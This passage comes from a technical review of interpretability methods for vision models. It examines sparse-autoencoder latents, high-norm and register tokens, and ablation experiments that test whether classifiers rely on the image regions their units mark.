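Han and colleagues report that the "despair" latent, whose activation peaks on bare floor, is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A heat map can't fully represent such a combination.

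Suppose the latent's activation is 6 when the pills and the face are both present and 0 with either one alone. Covering either one lowers it by 6. A method that divides the activation between them might give each a score of 3, but it would give the same scores to a latent for which pills and faces each add 3 independently. The iERF can show that both regions matter, but finding out whether the latent fires only when both are present requires covering them one at a time.

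Attribution can also make a roughly correct label more precise. One latent that seems to respond to open mouths also needs eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better. For latents on the class token, an iERF is the only map available. One such latent draws on green areas across the image.

### How common are non-local latents?

Han and colleagues call a latent non-local if its most active patches don't match its iERF. They checked the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, non-local latents were rare and were active only on the class token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of 24.

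The 14% estimate comes from 100 latents, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 22%. These first 100 may also be unrepresentative. If the latents keep their Matryoshka order, the first 100 are the broadest in each dictionary, and broad latents may be more likely to combine information from several places. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the judgements are subjective.

Still, about six in seven latents in the worst layer had maps that roughly agreed with the evidence, so most maps are a reasonable guide. However, the layers with the most non-local latents are close to the ones that researchers choose for mapping objects.

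### High-norm tokens

A different kind of misplaced activation comes from high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large values. They tend to appear in uniform areas such as sky or bare walls. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposed adding register tokens, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any image patch, to take over the role of the high-norm tokens.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the large values to a small number of neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly trained version of CLIP, these values appear after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons there are consistently very active on the affected tokens, and their activation maps match the positions of those tokens almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues call these neurons register neurons.

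They could also move the high-norm tokens. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to positions of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The large values then appeared at the chosen positions, even when these formed the shape of a heart. The model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3% when they moved the large values to an extra token outside the image, but dropped by about 20% when they set the register neurons to zero without moving anything.

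So the model depends on these activations, but their location hardly matters. A register neuron has a compact map that reliably falls on plain background, so someone looking only at its top-activating images might be wrongly convinced that it detects sky or walls.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) compared what high-norm and ordinary tokens contain in several models. They counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm. They trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class from a single patch token, and another linear layer to reconstruct the patch's pixels.

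| Model | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, high-norm | Pixel error, ordinary | Pixel error, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 801 | 1,506 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 573 | 984 |
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 337 | 926 |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 383 | 522 |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 3,945 | 3,687 |

In the first three models, high-norm tokens carry more information about the whole image and less about their own patch. DeiT3 is the most relevant of the three because it is an ordinary classifier trained on labels. DINOv2-S, the smallest DINOv2 model, has no real outliers, so its top 2% of tokens differ little from the rest in class accuracy. In Swin-S, which restricts attention to local windows, pixel reconstruction is instead slightly better from high-norm tokens.

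A single DeiT3-M token of ordinary norm is enough to identify the image's class, out of 1,000, 69% of the time. That is far more often than anyone could from a random 16-pixel square of the image, so ordinary tokens must also carry information about the whole image, as the few tokens with large norms do.

These results also help assess a conflicting account in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, which argues that high-norm tokens mainly store texture and background structure. That study trained an SAE on the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms in layer 8 of DINOv2-S, the model in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers. It named the latents by having a language model describe the patches where they were most active. If high-norm tokens sit on plain background, the descriptions will mention background and texture regardless of what the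 tokens contain.

### Shifting the picture by one patch

If where a latent fires depends on what the image shows there, its map should move with the image. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested this with two crops of the same image, the second shifted exactly one patch right and one patch down. Patches in both crops have identical pixels but slightly different surroundings and different grid positions.

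They aligned the two activation maps on these shared patches and measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance that activation must move to turn one map into the other. The contextual dependency score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared area, averaged over a latent's five top-activating images. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. A latent whose activation moves six patches scores 6/18.4, or 0.33.

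Ro and colleagues trained SAEs on the final layer of three CLIP models. In each model, most latents had low scores and a separate group had high scores. For ViT-B/16, they split the groups at a score of 0.14, which corresponds to an average movement of 2.6 patches. The table shows the share of unstable latents and the average activation of each group.

| CLIP model | Unstable latents | Unstable, ordinary tokens | Unstable, high-norm tokens | Stable, ordinary tokens | Stable, high-norm tokens |
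|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29% | 1.7 | 83.5 | 31.5 | 10.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15% | 2.7 | 171.6 | 52.4 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 32% | 8.9 | 173.7 | 50.9 | 89.3 |

The unstable latents are active almost entirely on high-norm tokens, so their maps mostly show where those tokens happened to form. They make up 29% of the latents in ViT-B/16. PatchSAE and CFM both use this backbone, although neither SAE was trained on quite the same vectors as those behind the 29% figure.

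Removing the unstable latents' contribution from the patch tokens hardly affected how well a linear probe could segment scenes. For ViT-B/16, the average IoU went from 25.9% to 26.0%. Removing the stable latents' contribution instead reduced it to 11.7%. Discarding unstable latents before drawing maps therefore seems to do little harm.

A high score is good evidence that a map's position doesn't follow the content, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the active patch holds the cause. The latent from the first section that responds to a dog's lead but is active on the dog's head would get a low score, because its activation moves with the head. A latent that always marks the same row of the grid would also get a low score, about 0.05, because its map is off by only one patch after alignment.

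### Would registers fix the maps?

Ma and colleagues tracked how high-norm tokens form in DINOv2-L. From about layer 13, the affected patches attended unusually strongly to the class token, with an average weight of 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them between layers 18 and 20.

The order suggests a cause, and the blocking experiment from the first section supports it. As Ma and colleagues lowered the cap on a patch's attention to the class token from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and zero, the average norm of the affected tokens fell from 354 to 289, 173 and 124. Ordinary background tokens stayed close to 50, so some excess remained even with the path fully blocked. These results are compatible with a role for the register neurons, which may amplify tokens that have already taken in information from the class token.

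A model without high-norm tokens can still put information in the wrong place. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside a box around the object. For convolutional networks, they used the average of all positions in place of the class token.

| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
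|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images with captions | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but didn't improve the score. The probability that a random patch falls inside the box equals the fraction of the image the box covers, so if boxes cover around 40% of the image on average, the transformers do no better than chance.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input of the transformer trained on labels. Its accuracy didn't fall when they masked the half of the patches most similar to the class token, which is the model's summary of the image, but it fell by up to 60% when they masked the least similar 70%. The tokens that most resembled the summary were therefore at patches whose pixels the model didn't need.

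Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer raised the box score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. So some of the mixing that misplaces information also seems to help the model classify images.

These scores describe whole tokens, and an SAE might still separate a token's information about its own patch from its information about the rest of the image. But latents can be misplaced in models with registers too. Fel and colleagues found the "Elsewhere" latents, which depend on an animal but are active around it, in a DINOv2 model with four register tokens.

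A more direct test would replace the pixels under a latent's active patches with pixels from another photograph and measure the activation on the same tokens. Repeating the replacement with an equal number of patches chosen by the iERF, and again with random ones, would show which set the activation depends on. This test would avoid blank canvases and work for a random sample of latents, without anyone judging by eye which ones are non-local.

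## Does the classifier use the regions that its units mark?

A unit can mark the right region, and respond to the pixels there, without affecting the predicted label. Its effect is easiest to work out when a linear classifier takes as input one number per unit for the whole image, because the class score is then a sum that one can divide among units and patches.

### Dividing a class score among patches

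Pooling reduces an activation map to a single number, usually its mean or its maximum. Write $z_k(p)$ for the activation of unit k at patch p, $w_k^c$ for the unit's weight for class c, and $b_c$ for a constant. With N patches and mean pooling, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p z_k(p)\Big) = b_c + \sum_k\sum_p \frac{w_k^c\,z_k(p)}{N}$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one unit at one patch. Summing a unit's terms over a region gives the exact amount that the unit contributes from that region. Summing all the units' terms at each patch gives the class activation map from the first section, apart from the division by N.

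With max pooling, the score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\,z_k(p_k^*)$$

where $p_k^*$ is the patch where unit k is most active. The unit's other patches contribute nothing.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 2.0 and an activation of 0.8 on 49 of 196 patches, and is inactive on the rest. Its mean activation is 49 × 0.8/196 = 0.2, so it adds 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the score under mean pooling. Under max pooling, it adds 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the unit became inactive on 48 of the 49 patches, its contribution would fall to about 0.008 under mean pooling but stay at 1.6 under max pooling. A max-pooled classifier can therefore depend on a unit without depending on how many patches it marks.

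Mean pooling has the opposite problem, because activations too weak to appear on a map still contribute to the score. If the same unit also had an activation of 0.1 on each of the other 147 patches, those patches would add 0.15 to the score, or 27% of the unit's total. PatchSAE's threshold of 0.2 would leave all of them off the map.

Neither kind of pooling uses a patch's position, so swapping the activations of two patches never changes the score. A patch's share of the score comes from its token, which may carry information from elsewhere in the image, as the attribution maps of Han and colleagues show.

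FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, extends the exact split to earlier layers. Each class score is a sum of concept contributions even when several layers lie between the concepts and the output. However, the weights in this sum depend on the image, so removing one concept can change the weights of the others. The split is therefore exact for the original image but doesn't predict the score after a concept is removed.

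### How accurate are classifiers built on localised units?

For CFM's classifier, Wittenmayer and colleagues use both max and mean pooling. They join the maximum and mean of each of its 8,192 latents across patches into one vector of 16,384 numbers, then train a linear layer on it with an L1 penalty that keeps most weights small or zero. Max pooling alone gave the same accuracy on ImageNet and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Most of the information the classifier needs is therefore available from each latent's strongest patch.

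SALF-CBM also puts a linear layer on pooled maps, but it learns the maps differently. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) draw a red circle at each position of a 7 by 7 grid in turn and use CLIP to score how well each concept's name fits the circled image. They then train a layer to predict these scores from the backbone's activations. The ImageNet model has 4,741 named concepts.

| Classifier | Backbone | ImageNet | Places365 |
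|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| DN-CBM, without patch-level maps | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 55.1% |
| CFM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 55.4% |
| SALF-CBM | ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 49.4% |
| The backbone's standard classifier | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 48.6% |

Classifying through localised units lowers CFM's accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet and does not lower it on Places365. SALF-CBM is less accurate than CFM because it uses a less accurate backbone, which it slightly outperforms. When Benou and Riklin Raviv limited each class to a few non-zero weights to make the explanations readable, SALF-CBM's ImageNet accuracy was still 75.3%.

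With the larger SigLIP-2 backbone, CFM reached 86.2%, compared with 87.6% for the backbone alone. A classifier on the smoothed patch tokens, without an SAE, reached 86.4%, so the SAE latents account for only 0.2 points of the 1.4-point drop.

High accuracy is not evidence of good maps, though, as CBM-Bench also showed. The version of CFM with an L1 penalty had by far the lowest mask consistency but still reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.8% for the standard version.

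The linear layer is also a new classifier. It reaches 78.9% using CFM's latents, so they contain enough information to identify most images. CLIP's own classifier compares a single summary of the image with class names, and it may use different information. Finding out what an existing classifier uses requires changing its activations and measuring the effect.

### Removing units from scene classifiers

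Researchers ablated convolutional channels before they applied SAEs to vision. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) set units of a scene-recognition AlexNet to zero. Removing one unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could clearly reduce accuracy on particular classes. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

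Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, related the effect of removing units to what those units mark. They tested how well VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, could tell each scene from the others, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

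| Units kept, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All | 81.4% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for other scenes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so the result can't come from choosing units to fit the test images.

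Units important to many classes also matched masks better than units important to few or none. This is some of the best evidence that units with meaningful maps matter to a classifier. But each removal set the unit to zero at every position, so the experiment shows that the network depends on the snow unit, but not whether it depends on the unit's activation on the snow.

### Removing PatchSAE's latents from CLIP

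Lim and colleagues tested CLIP's own classifier on ImageNet. This classifier compares the image's final vector with a text vector for each class name and chooses the class whose vector is closest, without training on ImageNet labels. They passed the layer-11 tokens through PatchSAE, set selected latents to zero, decoded the rest, and ran the remaining layer on the result.

CLIP's accuracy was 68.25% with the original tokens, 64.82% with all the latents kept, and 0.1% with all of them removed, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

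For each class, Lim and colleagues counted how many patches each latent was active on across the training images, and selected the k latents with the highest counts. They then either kept only these latents or removed only these. Accuracy rose steadily as they kept more of them and fell as they removed more. Random latents and latents that were often active across the whole dataset had little effect until the number kept or removed was large.

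*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports results from what appears to be the same test, using a standard SAE with an L1 penalty and 49,152 latents. The paper's own method, Sparsemax SAE, replaces the usual encoder with attention over the dictionary.

| Latents kept | Standard SAE | Sparsemax SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 42.1% |
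| 50 | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| All 49,152 | 63.7% | 65.1% |

With fifty latents, the Sparsemax SAE reaches 92% of its full accuracy, but the standard SAE reaches only 55% of its own. How concentrated the evidence seems therefore depends on the SAE as well as on CLIP.

Selecting latents by class may also make these figures too high. If the latents kept for a picture of a hen are the ones typical of hens, the selection itself adds information about the correct class. On a food dataset, a TopK SAE did better with 50 latents (57.9%) than with all of them (55.0%). That added information could explain the difference, but so could the removal of noise. Repeating the test with latents chosen for a different class would show how much the selection contributes.

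The random control is weak because most latents are inactive on any given token. PatchSAE has about 149 active latents per token out of 49,152, so a random set of 50 contains 0.15 active ones on average. Removing such a set changes almost nothing, regardless of what CLIP uses to classify the image. The frequently active latents are a better control. The most informative control would be latents that are as active in the same image as the ones being tested, but typical of other classes.

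The main limitation for this question is that PatchSAE encodes the class token together with the patch tokens, so removing a latent also removes it from the class token. By layer 11, the class token has already collected information from the patches and has only one layer left to pass through, so the whole drop in accuracy could come from changing that token. Removing latents from the patch tokens alone would test whether the latents' maps matter at that stage.

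### The same latents after adaptation

Lim and colleagues also studied MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a dataset by adding learned tokens to its image and text encoders without changing its weights. They wanted to know whether adapted models detect new things or classify images differently based on the same things. They applied the same SAE to CLIP before and after adaptation and compared which latents were prominent for each class. The table shows averages per class for the classes MaPLe was trained on.

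| Dataset | Prominent in both | Only before | Only after | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 points while the prominent latents hardly changed. MaPLe also classified more accurately than CLIP when both used only the same few latents. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes how latents map to classes. EuroSAT is the main exception, with about four newly prominent latents per class.

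Two models can therefore have nearly the same active latents and give different answers, so a map alone can't show how a model uses the marked regions. The improvement on Flowers102 didn't extend to flowers outside MaPLe's training classes, where accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.4%. This fits the idea that MaPLe learned new links to particular classes.

An SAE trained on CLIP might miss features that only the adapted model represents. Lim and colleagues partly addressed this by training another SAE on a MaPLe model adapted to ImageNet, and removing that SAE's latents gave similar results. But they didn't do this for EuroSAT, where new latents seem most likely.

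### SALVE: editing the final weights

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used latents to edit classifiers permanently. The main experiments used the small convolutional network ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Flovik trained the SAE on ResNet-18's pooled activations and on the transformer's class token. Its latents therefore have no activation maps, so Flovik used a gradient-based method similar to Grad-CAM to show which parts of the image they respond to.

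SALVE changes the weights of the last layer. If $w_{ij}$ connects activation j to class i, and $c_j$ is entry j of the chosen latent's decoder column, the new weight is

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\;1 \pm \alpha|c_j|\big)$$

with a minus sign to suppress the latent and a plus sign to strengthen it. For example, suppressing a latent with $c_j$ = 0.4 and α = 1.5 reduces a weight of 0.5 to 0.2.

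Suppressing the main latent for churches lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. The same kind of edit worked on the transformer. In a picture with both a church and a golf ball, the edit changed ResNet-18's answer from "church" to "golf ball".

Suppressing a latent for towers had a less predictable effect. It lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but hardly affected accuracy on churches. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. A latent can therefore respond strongly to a church without being necessary for recognising it.

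Flovik also measured how much suppression reduces the score for an image's correct class, excluding the constant, to zero. This critical value of α is low for images that depend heavily on one latent. The suppression curve for churches was similar across ten SAE training runs, but how well the edits worked depended on the classifier's training settings, including the batch size.

These edits weaken every activation that the latent's decoder column uses, including the parts that come from other latents, so they don't cleanly remove one latent. They also act after pooling, so they can't distinguish a church tower from a tower-like shape elsewhere in the picture.

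### Removing a latent without changing anything else

In the PatchSAE experiment, passing the tokens through the SAE lowered accuracy by 3.4 points even with all latents kept. Removing latents therefore shows their effect on this altered model, which may depend on some latents more than CLIP does. Lim and colleagues mention adding a "reconstruction score" back, following work on language models. If this means the SAE's error, adding it back with all latents kept would have restored the original 68.25%, so the reported comparison must have left it out.

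Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, avoids the problem by leaving the original tokens in place and subtracting only the latent's own contribution. If $\mathbf{h}_p$ is the token at patch p and $\mathbf{d}_k$ is the decoder column of latent k, the edited token, apart from a scaling factor, is

$$\mathbf{h}'_p = \mathbf{h}_p - z_k(p)\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the token.

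Li used this method to test whether a latent's effect depends on the SAE's random starting point. Li paired each latent with its closest counterpart in a second SAE, removed each one separately, and compared the changes in the backbone's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the backbone, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

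Even in the best setting, at least three in ten matched pairs had clearly different effects. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give more stable latents. Until someone shows that they do, a removal experiment with a single SAE gives weak evidence about any particular latent.

Even if removing a unit's activation has no side effects, it can underestimate the unit's role when other units or patches carry the same information. Under max pooling, for example, removing an activation of 0.8 at the unit's strongest patch lowers the pooled value by only 0.1 if the unit's second-strongest patch has an activation of 0.7.

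### Removing a latent only inside or outside a region

None of these removals tests whether the classifier uses a unit's activation in the region it marks. That requires removing the unit from some patches and leaving it in others. With $m_p$ equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the two edits are

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{in}}_p = \mathbf{h}_p - m_p\,z_k(p)\,\mathbf{d}_k, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{out}}_p = \mathbf{h}_p - (1-m_p)\,z_k(p)\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

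If a latent for wheels affects the class score through its activation on wheels, removing it inside the wheels' mask should lower the score about as much as removing it everywhere, and removing it outside the mask should have little effect. For the "Elsewhere" latents that Fel and colleagues found, which activate around animals, removal outside the animal's mask should lower the score about as much as removal everywhere, and removal inside it should have little effect.

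The closest published experiment seems to be in Sharma's *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It used ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network averages a 7 by 7 grid of activations before classifying. Sharma chose eight latents that responded to visible structures such as landing gear and cabin windows, and tested each on its 50 most active patches.

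| Latent removed | Where | Average drop in the correct class's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen latent | Its most active position | 0.007 |
| Chosen latent | All 49 positions | 0.098 |
| Random latent | All 49 positions | 0.000 |

These drops are relative to the score with the SAE's reconstruction in place, so they exclude the effect of reconstruction. None of the removals changed the classifier's prediction.

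The most active position accounts for about 7% of the effect of removing the latent everywhere, although it is only 2% of the grid. The other 48 positions include the rest of the landing gear or windows as well as the background, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from inside the marked structure. Mean pooling also keeps the effect of any one position small, because it divides the change by 49.

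Sharma also blurred the image itself. Blurring a 3 by 3 block of cells around the most active position lowered the correct class's score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, compared with 1.1 and 4.5% for a random block elsewhere. The marked areas clearly affect the classifier's output, but random blocks contain more sky and runway, so blocks from other parts of the aircraft would be a fairer control.

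Blurring also removes everything else in the area, including what other latents respond to. For a latent that mostly marks the fairings under the wings, blurring the block changed 54% of predictions, while removing the latent from the whole grid lowered the score by only 0.012. The classifier therefore relies heavily on that part of the image but barely uses the latent that marks it.

Benou and Riklin Raviv edited concept maps within a region, but only in one example. SALF-CBM had labelled a traffic light as a parking meter. Raising the values of the concepts "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the area of the traffic lights corrected the label. If the model pools by averaging, raising them by the same amount over an equally large area of sky would have had the same effect. The example shows that these concepts influence the label, but not that the region does. *Spatially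 Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) makes the related criticism that SALF-CBM localises concepts without directly showing how much each region contributes to the prediction.

Bau and colleagues found that the location of an edit did matter in a network that generates pictures of buildings. Switching on 20 units for doors added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The later layers made the effect of the edit depend on its surroundings, which a linear layer on pooled values can't do.

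For a linear classifier with mean pooling, such as one trained on the averaged half of CFM's vector, the test needs no new runs, because the formula at the start of this section already gives each region's contribution. For CLIP or an ordinary vision transformer, the edit must change the patch tokens at several layers and leave the class token as it is. By layer 11, the class token may already contain the information about the wheels that the classifier uses, so removing the latent only at that layer could have no effect even if the classifier relied on that region earlier.

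The region should come from a human mask, because if it is defined by the unit's own strong activations, only weak activations remain outside it. Subtracting equally large vectors in random directions at the same patches would be a useful control, since it would show how much any disturbance of that size affects the classifier.
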